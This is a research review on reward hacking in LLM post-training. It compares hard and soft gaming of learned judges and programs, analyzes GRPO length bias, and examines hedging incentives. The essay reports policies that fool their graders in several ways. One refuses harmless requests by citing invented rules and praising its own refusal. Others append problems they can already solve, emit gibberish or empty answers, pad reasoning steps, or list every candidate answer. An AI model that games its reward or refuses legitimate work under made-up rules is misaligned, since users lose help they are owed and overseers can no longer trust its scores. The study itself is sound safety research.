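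Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, asked whether judges that reason before scoring provide better training signals than judges that score immediately. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a large model in place of human raters, in this case the open model gpt-oss-120b. This gold judge scored answers to ordinary chatbot requests on a scale from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller Qwen3 models as judges on about 164,000 of these scores. Some learned to predict the score directly, while others also learned from the gold judge's chains of reasoning.

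Each trained judge was then the only source of reward for three small policies, built from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. Training used GRPO without a KL penalty for up to 1,200 steps of at least 1,024 answers each, so a full run produced more than a million answers. In preliminary runs, policies had tended to write text designed to win high scores, so Liu and colleagues told the judges to look for such text and rate it very poorly.

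Policies exploited every judge that scored without reasoning, from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters. Most policies eventually received the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell steeply. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores still fell, but later and from a higher peak.

Adding a KL penalty did not help either. Liu and colleagues tried four weights between 0.001 and 0.1 with the 14-billion-parameter judge and the Llama policy, and the gold score collapsed in much the same way with all four. These penalties may have been too weak. In the earlier example of a rare exploit that became common, the divergence was about 3.5, so a weight of 0.1 would subtract roughly 0.35 points from the reward, on a scale where a good exploit can gain several. GRPO rescales rewards, so the real trade-off differs. The sweep also covered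 only one judge and one policy, and it did not test much heavier penalties.

The reasoning judges seemed far better. Policies trained against them improved slowly on the gold score until between step 700 and step 1,000, then very quickly. But when Liu and colleagues read the Llama policy's answers, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. It refused harmless requests, citing an invented rule that banned exactly what the user had asked for. It then marked the answer as finished and added a review that praised the refusal. When one user asked for a short essay on personal habits, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9. The policy used this strategy consistently in the more than 100 answers that Liu and colleagues inspected.

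This is hard gaming, since the policy earned nearly full reward without doing the task. The judge was a neural network with no tests to overwrite and no reference answer to match, and it did not change during the run. Stopping training at step 500 would probably have shown only slow improvement. The result supports the explanation based on optimization strength over the one based on signal type.

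The gold judge should have exposed the exploit but rewarded it, even after Liu and colleagues rewrote the judge's instructions several times to target the pattern. The exploit also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, just above DeepSeek-R1 and second only to o3 among the released models compared. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's harder technical prompts.

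Another Llama policy, trained against a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical prompts. It had learned to add requirements that the user had not set but its own answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to attribute these requirements to the user and mark the other answer down.

Policies built from the two Qwen models did much worse on the benchmark, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the base models. The models may have differed in how readily they refused requests before training, which would affect how soon a run could find this strategy.

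A judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of the results of training against it. The largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement, yet only training against the second led to high gold scores. Training against reasoning judges that had not been trained on the gold judge's reasoning also led to low gold scores. A plausible interpretation is that a judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning also learns its blind spots, so the same answers fool both. If so, hard gaming can look like rapid progress in an evaluation that relies on a similar model.

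### A program and a learned verifier on the same problems

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared learned verifiers with a program, whereas Liu and colleagues compared learned judges with one another. It used the same policy (Qwen2.5-7B), math problems and training recipe for every verifier, including the program. Each verifier compared a final answer with a reference and returned yes or no. Training used GRPO with 8,192 answers per step, no KL penalty and the looser clipping that *DAPO* introduced.

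The rule-based programs almost never accepted a wrong answer, but they rejected about 14% of correct ones, for example when a model gave an angle in degrees and the reference gave it in radians. Huang and colleagues therefore combined a program with a language model that rechecked only the answers the program had rejected. With an off-the-shelf model of 1.5 billion parameters doing the rechecking, the policy's average accuracy reached 57.3%, compared with 55.0% for the program alone.

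They then fine-tuned the small model to be a better verifier. Among the answers that the program rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and 73% of the answers it accepted were correct, up from 68%. When they used it to supply the reward, however, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps, or 3.7 million answers, and correctness, as judged by GPT-4o, later fell steeply. The policy had begun to answer with a single symbol or with long stretches of gibberish. When the program supplied the reward in the same training setup, the reward stayed close to GPT-4o's judgment.

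The fine-tuned verifier also failed on two other sets of problems. On the general science set, the reward and GPT-4o's judgment diverged after about 200 steps. The resulting model scored 35.9% on a science benchmark, compared with 41.4% after training with the program alone and 36.4% before training.

In this comparison, with the same amount of optimization, sharp exploits appeared with a learned verifier but not with a program, which is the reverse of what the signal-type explanation predicts. However, the task favored the program, which only had to compare two short answers and never ran the policy's code.

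The off-the-shelf verifier did not fail during training, and neither did xVerify-3B, a fine-tuned verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. The training reward from xVerify-3B never differed from GPT-4o's judgment by more than 0.004. Huang and colleagues suggest that verifiers that write out their reasoning are easier to exploit, because an answer can influence the reasoning before the verdict. This is consistent with the case of gpt-oss-120b, whose reasoning led it to give a refusal a top score.

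The off-the-shelf model could also be fooled, however. When Huang and colleagues tested it with worthless answers, it accepted 23.6% of those made of meaningless symbols and 20.8% of the gibberish ones. The fine-tuned model accepted 29.5% and 10.6%. These rates are too similar to explain why only one model failed in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policies weren't strong enough to exploit the off-the-shelf model. Luck in sampling may also have contributed.

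The prompts might also matter, because in Huang and colleagues' static tests the fine-tuned verifier saw the original question, while the off-the-shelf model saw only the two answers. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that including the question can make a judge much easier to fool. They gave judges ten responses with no content, such as a lone punctuation mark or a phrase that only announces a solution. On one set of math problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted such responses 78.7% of the time when its prompt included the question and 2.8% when it did not. Leaving out the question helped much less on a set of general reasoning questions.

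Zhao and colleagues began this work after one of their training runs collapsed. Qwen2.5-72B judged the policy's answers against references, and the policy learned to write only an opening phrase. Its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens while its KL divergence from the starting model surged. This judge was about 50 times the size of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier, so the problem isn't confined to small judges. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models accepted fewer empty responses than the 32B and 72B models.

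Proprietary models of the time accepted empty responses less often. Averaged over five sets of questions, GPT-4o accepted 14.6% of them and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%, compared with 66.8% for Qwen2.5-72B. Newer judges may do better.

A developer can also repair a learned judge. Zhao and colleagues took the first sentences of 20,000 solutions, which usually announce a method without applying it, and labeled them all wrong. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained with these extra examples accepted only 0.1% of the empty responses on average and agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. But these rates come from a fixed list of responses, and a policy in training can switch to others, as in Lyu and colleagues' patching experiment.

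### One reward model, hard and soft gaming

The same learned model can lead to either kind of gaming, depending on how developers turn its output into a reward. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built a 14-billion-parameter *process reward model*, which checks each step of a math solution before giving an overall verdict. It was not given a reference answer. They used it to train a 7-billion-parameter math model with GRPO and a very light KL penalty (weight 0.001).

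When the final verdict alone set the reward, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append a different problem it could already solve. The reward model graded the appended solution and gave full marks. Within 50 to 100 steps, the reward reached its maximum and accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero. Another version of the reward model, which gave a verdict without checking the steps, failed suddenly at about step 400. Since the policy and the training recipe were the same, the difference in timing probably came from the reward signal.

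Rahman and colleagues closed this loophole with a few formatting rules, enforceable by a program, requiring one final answer and nothing after it. Training then remained stable. The policy trained with the version of the reward model that explained its judgment of each step averaged 47.4% accuracy on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for the policy trained with an exact check of the final answer against a reference.

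They also tried rewarding the individual steps, with the formatting rules still in force. One version of the reward was

0.4 × share of steps marked correct + 0.6 × verdict

where the verdict is 1 or 0. The policy responded by splitting simple calculations into more and more steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later on. This is soft gaming, because the policy still worked on the problem and the change built up gradually.

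Extra steps add very little reward. If the reward model marks one step wrong in either case, an answer with 38 of 39 steps correct earns only about 0.01 more than one with 18 of 19. But when all the answers in a group get the same verdict, their rewards differ only by the share of correct steps, and GRPO's rescaling can turn that small difference into a large advantage. Under another formula, which divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, the policy did the opposite and put its whole solution into a single step.

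The reward model that explained each step contributed to both the appending and the splitting, so the fact that it was learned can't by itself explain why one was hard gaming and the other soft. The change from a verdict to a graded score might explain the difference, but Rahman and colleagues had also removed the formatting rules in the appending case and kept them in the splitting case. Without those rules, the graded reward might have led to appending too.

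### A rubric that stayed soft

Some long runs against a learned judge do not end in a sharp exploit. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer open-ended questions in medicine and science. Each question had its own *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. An LLM judge decided whether the answer met each criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b.

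To measure gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues had three more capable models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, grade the same answers. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and counted a new credit as incorrect only if all three models rejected it. With the weak judge, the incorrect share of new credit rose over the run from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

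The policy got incorrect credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, implying a point without making it, or mentioning the right general topic, rather than for submitting symbols or refusing to answer. Each of the three accounted for roughly a third of the incorrect credit, and the proportions barely changed during training. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions. More optimization thus brought more of the same gaming, as the signal-type explanation predicts for learned signals. In medicine, the rise was about the same for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so greater capability didn't change the outcome either.

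Some of the gaming exploited flaws in the rubrics, not errors by the judge. After training with the stronger judge in medicine, the three reference models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The trained policy's answers covered more points but were less concise, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, and only about 9% to being correct or leaving something out. The sufficiency verifier in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, a program, had a similar flaw and also encouraged padding.

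Several things may explain why these runs stayed soft and Liu and colleagues' runs did not. The soft runs ended after about 475 steps, before the point at which the Llama policy's gold score began to rise sharply. They also used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, although a penalty of that size made little difference in Liu and colleagues' sweep. A rubric also offers many small rewards for slightly better coverage, so a policy can keep gaining without any drastic change in behavior. On the other hand, the judge graded all the criteria in one pass, so a good enough deception might have earned credit on most of them at once. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each condition only once, and a longer run would show whether the softness lasts.

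### Whether a yes-or-no judge is really a program

Defenders of the signal-type explanation can reasonably reply to much of this evidence that the type of gaming might depend on whether the judge's output is all-or-nothing, not on whether a neural network produced it. Huang et al. and Zhao et al. studied judges that compared an answer with a reference and returned a yes or a no, as a program that checks math answers does. The rubric runs and the inflated step counts fit this reply, since both involved graded scores and soft gaming.

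The refusals are harder to reconcile with it. In Liu and colleagues' main experiments, the judge saw no reference answer, and the reward was the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability that the judge gave each one. The reward could therefore take any value between 0 and 9, yet this graded signal produced the most elaborate exploit. Rahman and colleagues' reward model gave a yes or a no, but it also had no reference answer. A yes-or-no format isn't enough to cause hard gaming either, because all the verifiers in Huang and colleagues' experiments used it, and training against several of them did not produce hard gaming.

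The refusals also suggest that another property might matter. An LLM judge reads the answer as text, which can include claims about the rules, what the user wanted or how good the answer is. If the judge grades as though these claims were true, the policy has changed the standard it is graded by. This is the closest a policy comes to having write access to a learned judge, and it can happen even when the judge runs on a separate server. Using a graded scale or having no reference answer doesn't prevent this.

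Part of the reply remains plausible, because even Liu and colleagues' graded scale has a maximum that a policy can reach and hold, while a traditional reward model usually has none. For traditional reward models under prolonged training without a penalty, the best evidence is still Gao and colleagues' curves of average scores, which can't settle the question. But accepting the reply would make the signal-type explanation a claim about how signals report their scores, rather than about programs and neural networks, because a developer could produce or avoid hard gaming by changing how either kind of signal reports its score.

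An experiment could test this with a single judge that gives graded scores. One copy of a policy would train on the raw score, and another on the same score converted to a yes or no at a fixed threshold. Two more copies would repeat this with a reference answer in the judge's prompt. All four would have the same problems, formatting rules, number of samples and length of training. They would also start with the same low rate of the same few exploits, to reduce the effect of luck in finding them. If the judge's output format is the cause, hard gaming should become dominant under the yes-or-no reward and stay rare under the graded one, with or without a reference.

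The experimenters would have to choose the threshold carefully, because a strict one might reject an exploit that a lenient one accepts. They would also have to report how often each version of the reward accepted each exploit, compared with ordinary answers. Training a fifth copy against a traditional reward model with no maximum score would show whether a ceiling matters. People would have to read a sample of the answers too, since a gold judge built from a similar language model might approve of the exploit.

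## Why responses grow longer under verifiable rewards

Soft gaming of learned reward models often makes responses longer. But responses also grow longer when a program supplies the reward and checks only the final answer. The responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained with rule-based rewards, grew longer throughout training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. If the growth was soft gaming instead, then programs and learned reward models both cause it, and the type of signal matters less than it seems to.

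Responses can grow longer under a correctness check for three reasons. First, longer reasoning may solve more problems, so the score and true quality rise together. Second, the *training loss*, the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model, may push the model toward long answers even when the reward doesn't favor them. Third, the reward signal may contain an error that gives longer answers higher scores. Only this third cause leads to soft gaming. Growth caused by the training loss need not raise the score.

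### How the loss can favor long wrong answers

GRPO gives each answer a single advantage but updates the model token by token, so the loss has to spread that advantage over the answer's tokens. The original version divides each answer's loss by its length. Leaving aside clipping and the KL penalty, the push on each token is

advantage / number of tokens in the answer

In the earlier example, two of eight answers were correct and had an advantage of +1.73, while six were wrong and had −0.58. Suppose that some of the answers are 200 tokens long and others 800:

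| | 200 tokens | 800 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, push per token | +0.0087 | +0.0022 |
| Wrong answer, push per token | −0.0029 | −0.0007 |

GRPO penalizes each token of the 800-token wrong answer a quarter as much as each token of the 200-token one, although the check gave both a score of 0. It also reinforces each token of the short correct answer four times as strongly as each token of the long one. The effect is the same as if the developers had ranked short correct answers first, then long correct answers, then long wrong answers, and short wrong answers last.

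Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias. They also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that many RLHF projects used. All five divided by the length of each answer, although PPO's formula doesn't, and this mismatch predates GRPO. Some RLHF runs therefore probably had the same bias, in addition to any preference for length in their reward models.

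The bias doesn't have to change the average length. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group, so if correct and wrong answers have the same mix of lengths, the pull toward shorter correct answers cancels the pull toward longer wrong ones. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, consider the bias fairly minor in GRPO for this reason. But the two pulls may not stay balanced for long, because correct answers can shrink only so far before the model lacks room to solve the problem, while wrong answers can grow until they reach the length limit.

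Dr. GRPO, a correction by Liu, Chen and colleagues, divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the maximum answer length. A token in a long wrong answer then gets the same penalty as a token in a short one. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, so the advantages in the example become +0.75 and −0.25.

This second change could also affect hard gaming. Under standard GRPO, an exploit's advantage is about 53% higher when it is the only success in a group of eight than when it is one of two. Under Dr. GRPO, the advantage is 0.875 instead of 0.75, only about 17% higher.

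### What happened when researchers changed the loss

Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on math problems with both losses, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Length rose along with the reward under both, so the division can't explain all of the growth. Under GRPO, however, answers kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, and under Dr. GRPO they didn't. On five math benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter, while its accuracy was about the same. The reward was identical in the two runs, so the extra length under GRPO came from the loss. (Dr. GRPO changes two parts of the loss at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the division completely.)

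Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, measured the lengths of correct and wrong answers separately. They trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Under GRPO, correct answers became only slightly longer, while wrong answers first became shorter, then much longer. They also fine-tuned copies of the model on its own answers. A copy trained only on correct answers kept its answers about the same length, while a copy also trained to avoid its wrong answers wrote longer ones, as under GRPO.

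They conclude that wrong answers cause most of the growth in length and that the growth isn't a sign of better reasoning. The measurements fit the arithmetic, but they have two weaknesses. First, the copy that learned only from correct answers didn't grow longer responses, but it also learned less. It solved 53.6% of the test puzzles, compared with 65.9% for the copy that learned from both correct and wrong answers and 71.4% for GRPO. Second, as a model improves, it stops failing on easy puzzles, so its remaining wrong answers come from harder puzzles, on which it may have written more all along.

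Samineni and colleagues attribute the growth to the division combined with GRPO's practice of giving every token in an answer the same advantage. Dr. GRPO also gives every token the same advantage, yet it curbed the growth, so the division is probably responsible. Wrong answers also seem to help training for reasons unrelated to the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the contributions of correct and wrong answers and found the same performance trends with Dr. GRPO's loss as with the standard one.

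*R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller change in the same direction on grade-school math. Between step 100 and late training under GRPO, wrong answers grew from an average of 281 tokens to 295, while correct ones stayed at 212. These averages come from only 100 test problems, and the model probably solved most of them, so the averages for wrong answers come from very few cases.

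The same division can also make answers shorter. GSPO (group sequence policy optimization) is a variant of GRPO that measures how much the probability of a whole answer has changed, whereas GRPO measures this for each token. If the change is too large, GSPO leaves the whole answer out of the update. Liu, Yin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with each algorithm, changing only the loss. Answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO.

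Their explanation is that GSPO discards more wrong answers than correct ones, partly because it was used with the looser upper clipping limit from *DAPO*. Correct answers then dominate the update, and among correct answers the division favors short ones. They removed the bias by multiplying each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division, and called the result LUSPO. Answers became longer and accuracy rose:

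| Loss without the division, compared with the original | Model | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO instead of GRPO (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Wrong answers much shorter | About the same |
| LUSPO instead of GSPO (Liu, Yin and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B | 2,611 → 3,940 | 37.3% → 41.3% |
| LUSPO instead of GSPO (Liu, Yin and colleagues) | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,757 → 11,014 | 68.0% → 80.0% |

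Removing the division thus shortened answers in one algorithm and lengthened them in another. Liu, Yin and colleagues take the longer answers under LUSPO as a sign of greater ability, since extra length gives the model more room to explore. That may be right, but the new loss also gives long correct solutions more weight in training. The model could have improved by learning more from those solutions, with longer answers as a side effect that contributed little to the improvement.

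### A derivation that finds no length exploit

Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Cliff*. They derive that GRPO lengthens answers only when correct answers are already longer than wrong ones, and infer that a model can't exploit length.

Their argument counts decisions to continue or stop. An answer of L tokens contains L − 1 tokens that continue it and one that ends it. If every token gets its answer's advantage A, the answer contributes A × (L − 1) toward continuing and A × 1 toward stopping, a net push of A × (L − 2). Over a whole group the advantages add up to zero, so the "−2" disappears and the total is the sum of A × L. With a yes-or-no reward, this equals

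N × σ × (average length of correct answers − average length of wrong answers)

where N is the number of answers and σ is the standard deviation of their rewards. Neither N nor σ can be negative, so the direction depends only on which answers are longer.

The accounts differ because they assume different losses. Han and colleagues use the version from *DAPO*, which divides the group's total loss by its total number of tokens, so every token has the same weight. Both Liu, Chen and colleagues, and Samineni and colleagues analyze the original version, which divides each answer's loss by that answer's length.

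The same answers and rewards can push a model toward longer or shorter responses, depending on the loss. For example, a group might have two correct answers of 400 tokens each, three wrong answers of 200 tokens and three wrong answers of 800 tokens. The wrong answers average 500 tokens, so Han and colleagues' formula gives a push of about −350, toward shorter answers. If we apply the same count to the original loss, each answer contributes A × (L − 2)/L, and the total is about +0.004, a push toward longer answers. Only the signs are comparable, because the two losses have different scales. The signs differ because the original loss penalizes each token of the 200-token wrong answers much more heavily than each token of the 800-token ones.

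The derivation is convincing for the loss it assumes, but it doesn't rule out all useless length. It compares answers to the same problem. Across a whole test set, a model's wrong answers may be longer simply because hard problems lead to both long answers and mistakes, and that pattern doesn't show whether GRPO will make answers longer or shorter.

"Correct" in the formula also means that the check accepted the answer. Suppose a poorly written checking program accepted any response that contained the right number. Responses that listed many numbers would then pass more often, and the same formula would predict increasingly long lists. This would be soft gaming of a program, and a better loss function wouldn't prevent it.

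Finally, length can correlate with correctness without causing it. Han and colleagues call GRPO a "faithful amplifier" of whatever correlation between length and correctness the samples contain. As in the toy model from *Trait Hitchhiking*, a trait that accompanies success can spread even if it doesn't cause the success.

### Whether the extra length helps

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested how much length is useful by training groups of models with the same setup but different length penalties. Most of their runs used *DAPO*'s loss, which doesn't have the per-answer bias. In many cases accuracy rose with average length, peaked, then leveled off or fell. On a math competition, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a length penalty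 solved 19.5% with answers of more than 12,000 tokens. The same pattern appeared in code generation with another model, but for Qwen3-1.7B the version without a penalty matched or slightly outperformed the others.

As answers got longer, the most common answer to each problem was correct more often, but individual answers varied more. The extra length might therefore still help someone who takes a majority vote over many answers, even when it makes a single answer less reliable.

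This isn't soft gaming, because the long-winded version scored lower on the check than the version with a penalty. Neither the per-answer division nor an explicit reward for length can explain the excess length, but amplified correlation might. If longer answers to a problem were correct somewhat more often during training, GRPO would have favored length, even though accuracy might not keep rising as all answers got longer.

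*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) varied the strength of a length penalty. Answers grew longer as the penalty weakened. Accuracy improved at first, but beyond a certain point longer answers brought only marginal or inconsistent gains.

The choice of training problems can also reverse the trend. When Liu, Yin and colleagues trained their text-and-image model with GSPO on a dataset of visual questions, its answers became much shorter. When they added math problems and kept the same loss, its answers became longer. They attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning that the math problems require. Yet both models averaged 43.6% accuracy on six image-reasoning benchmarks. The longer answers may still have helped with math.

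### When the signal itself pays for length

*Cliff* also includes a case in which the reward was at fault. Han and colleagues' method uses a language model as a teacher, which finds the first mistake in each wrong answer, so that training can treat the correct beginning more leniently than the rest. A setting called λ controls how much positive credit the beginning earns. The student in this comparison was Qwen3-4B:

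| Training | Average length in tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with the correctness check alone | 1,279 | 61.7% |
| Cliff, no positive credit (λ = 0) | 1,506 | 65.7% |
| Cliff, half credit (λ = 0.5) | 1,481 | 64.7% |
| Cliff, full credit (λ = 1) | 1,959 | 64.0% |

When Cliff gave no positive credit for correct tokens before the first mistake, it produced longer answers than GRPO and was more accurate. With full credit for those tokens, answers grew by another 30% and accuracy fell by 1.7 points. Han and colleagues suggest that the model learned to extend the safe early part of a solution, because each correct token there earned credit whether or not it brought the solution closer. This looks like soft gaming, but the only evidence for that explanation is the pattern of length and accuracy.

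A reward for correct outcomes doesn't always lengthen responses. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with GRPO on an outcome reward alone ended up writing almost nothing before its answer. With rubric-based rewards and no length penalty, its responses grew without limit, with no matching gain in correctness.

Learned reward models can favor length more directly, because length can change the score even when correctness stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five learned reward models on grade-school math problems. For each problem, they prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct answer of about 171 words, and a version of the correct answer padded to about 477 words. Padding should not change how often a reward model without length bias prefers the correct answer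 to the wrong one.

All five reward models had some length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model based on DeBERTa could barely distinguish the short correct answer from the wrong one, yet usually preferred the padded correct answer. On a broader benchmark, the correlation between its scores and answer length was 0.61. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

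Fein and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining by removing a direction in the reward model's internal activity that separated padded answers from short ones. For the DeBERTa model, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.07. They also had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers to further math problems. After the correction, the average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the average strength of the correlation between score and length for a given problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007. These tests concern scoring and selection, so they don't show how long a policy's answers would become after training against each reward model.

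A learned reward model differs most clearly from a correctness check when the model being trained has mastered a problem. If all eight answers are correct, a yes-or-no check gives them all an advantage of zero, and neither version of GRPO changes anything. A learned reward model still gives the eight answers different scores. If its scores favor longer or shorter answers, training will keep pushing length in that direction even though correctness can no longer improve.

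### What length can reveal about the two explanations

A bias in the loss acts at every update, so its effects can build up over a long run even if the model gains no reward from them. Longer answers under verifiable rewards therefore don't by themselves show that strong optimization leads to soft gaming with any signal. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' GRPO run, answers kept growing while the reward improved only slowly. More training made answers longer in that run, but the extra length was not a better way to earn reward.

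Comparing the length of answers from RLHF and RLVR doesn't isolate the type of signal either, unless both runs use the same loss and similar problems. Even then, the result depends on the particular signal. Some learned reward models now penalize length, and a program can encourage padding, as the sufficiency verifier did by rewarding superfluous features. The static judges that rewarded longer web-page code fit the usual view that learned signals favor length, but Fein and colleagues' newer reward models don't.

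Response length is more informative when the loss weights every token equally and researchers also measure true quality. If the training score and true quality both rise with length, the extra reasoning is probably useful, or at least accompanies something useful. If only the training score rises, the signal is rewarding length, which is soft gaming whether the signal is a program or a neural network. If neither rises, the loss or the data may be causing the growth. Length growth under the original GRPO loss can't be interpreted this way until someone repeats the run with a different loss.

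None of this tests the central claim about hard gaming, because a model can write long responses without attempting a sharp exploit. But length and hard gaming could be indirectly connected. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models tended to game tasks more when they had more room to reason, although the effect reversed in some settings. A loss that lengthens reasoning might therefore give a model more chances to notice a loophole, even with the same reward signal and amount of training.

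## Hedging, bluffing and guessing under verifiable rewards

People use "hedging" for three different behaviors. A model may give several candidate answers so that one of them matches, which is easier in a longer response. It may choose a claim that the checker cannot disprove. Or it may express uncertainty, by stating low confidence or saying "I don't know".

The reward for hedging, bluffing and guessing depends on how the program checks the response. A strict check that compares a single final answer with a reference gives no reward to a response that hedges by listing several answers. A looser check that searches for the reference anywhere in the response rewards such lists, and so does one that measures only recall, because extra items don't lower the score. Bluffing earns reward when the program gives credit by default to claims it can't disprove, for example because no test failed. Saying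 "I don't know" usually earns nothing, the same as a wrong answer. A lucky guess earns as much as an answer the model had good reason to give.

### Which answer earns the most

Suppose a model's best answer has probability p of being correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and b for "I don't know". Answering earns an average reward of p, so it is the better choice when p exceeds b. Most checkers set b to zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right earns more on average than "I don't know".

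Developers can also set the threshold with a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, then answering with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)λ on average. This is positive when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%.

A checker that accepts a match with any of k candidates changes the best response. Suppose a match earns 1, a miss earns 0 and "I don't know" earns 0.5, and the model's two most likely candidates have probabilities of 40% and 25%. If the model may give only one answer, it should abstain, since the expected reward for answering is 0.4. If it may give two, it should answer, since the expected reward rises to 0.65 even though the probabilities are the same. An extra candidate never lowers the expected reward, so the best response is to list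 as many as the checker allows.

A common remedy is the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, so superfluous items lower it. When only one answer is correct and the model lists k candidates including that one, F1 is 2/(k + 1). The average rewards in the example are then:

| Candidates listed | Any match accepted | F1 score | Strict single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
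| 2 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0 |

F1 removes the reason to list everything, but two candidates still have a slightly higher expected score than one. In general, adding a second candidate raises the expected score if it is more than half as likely to be correct as the first. Only the strict check makes the model commit to one answer.

### Models that list too much

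The clearest measured case involves tool calls rather than final answers. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B to answer chemistry questions with software tools, such as a database lookup or a molecular weight calculator. A program compared the model's calls with a reference list, which averaged 3.15 calls per question. One version of the reward measured only recall, so unnecessary calls did not lower it.

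After 100 steps of GRPO, the model trained on that reward made 18.33 calls per question. These included 98% of the required calls, up from 86% before training, but precision fell from 85% to 20%. In 97% of attempts, the model used up its budget without answering the question. Half of the calls repeated a tool it had already used. Exact repeats can't raise recall, so some of this excess wasn't hedging and happened because the reward gave the model no incentive to stop. When Dariani and colleagues used F1 as the reward instead, the model made about three calls per question and always finished.

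Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *VLM-R1* when they trained a vision-language model to draw boxes around objects in images. Their prompts named the objects that were present along with a few that weren't. The standard scoring program ignored any category missing from the image, so the model could name every category without penalty, and it did, often with duplicate boxes. On a broader test that counted such mistakes, its score fell from 14.2 before training to 11.8. Shen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by the ratio of true objects to predicted ones whenever the model predicted too many, and the score rose to 21.1.

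In a third case, an access-control experiment by Arunkumar and colleagues, a verifier that scored only recall led the model to name more features as reasons for a decision, up from 6.1 to 7.4 on average. By the end, the verifier's score had reached 0.974, but the true reward had fallen.

There is much less evidence that models list several *final answers* to a question with one correct answer. *ZeroSearch* (2025), which trains models to use search, mentions that in preliminary runs an exact-match reward led to very long answers that were more likely to include the correct one. It gives no figures, and a strict exact match would reject such answers, so the check may have been looser than its name suggests. *R1-Searcher* (2025) compared exact match with F1 and with "cover" exact match, which only requires the reference to appear somewhere in the answer. Exact match led to the shortest responses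 of the three, but response length doesn't measure how many candidates a model listed.

In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) deliberately rewarded lists by training Qwen3-8B to give three different answers and rewarding each correct one. When a question has only one correct answer, this is the any-match reward in the table. On questions with some of the evidence removed, the three answers included the correct one 27% of the time, compared with 23% for a model trained to give one answer and then asked for three.

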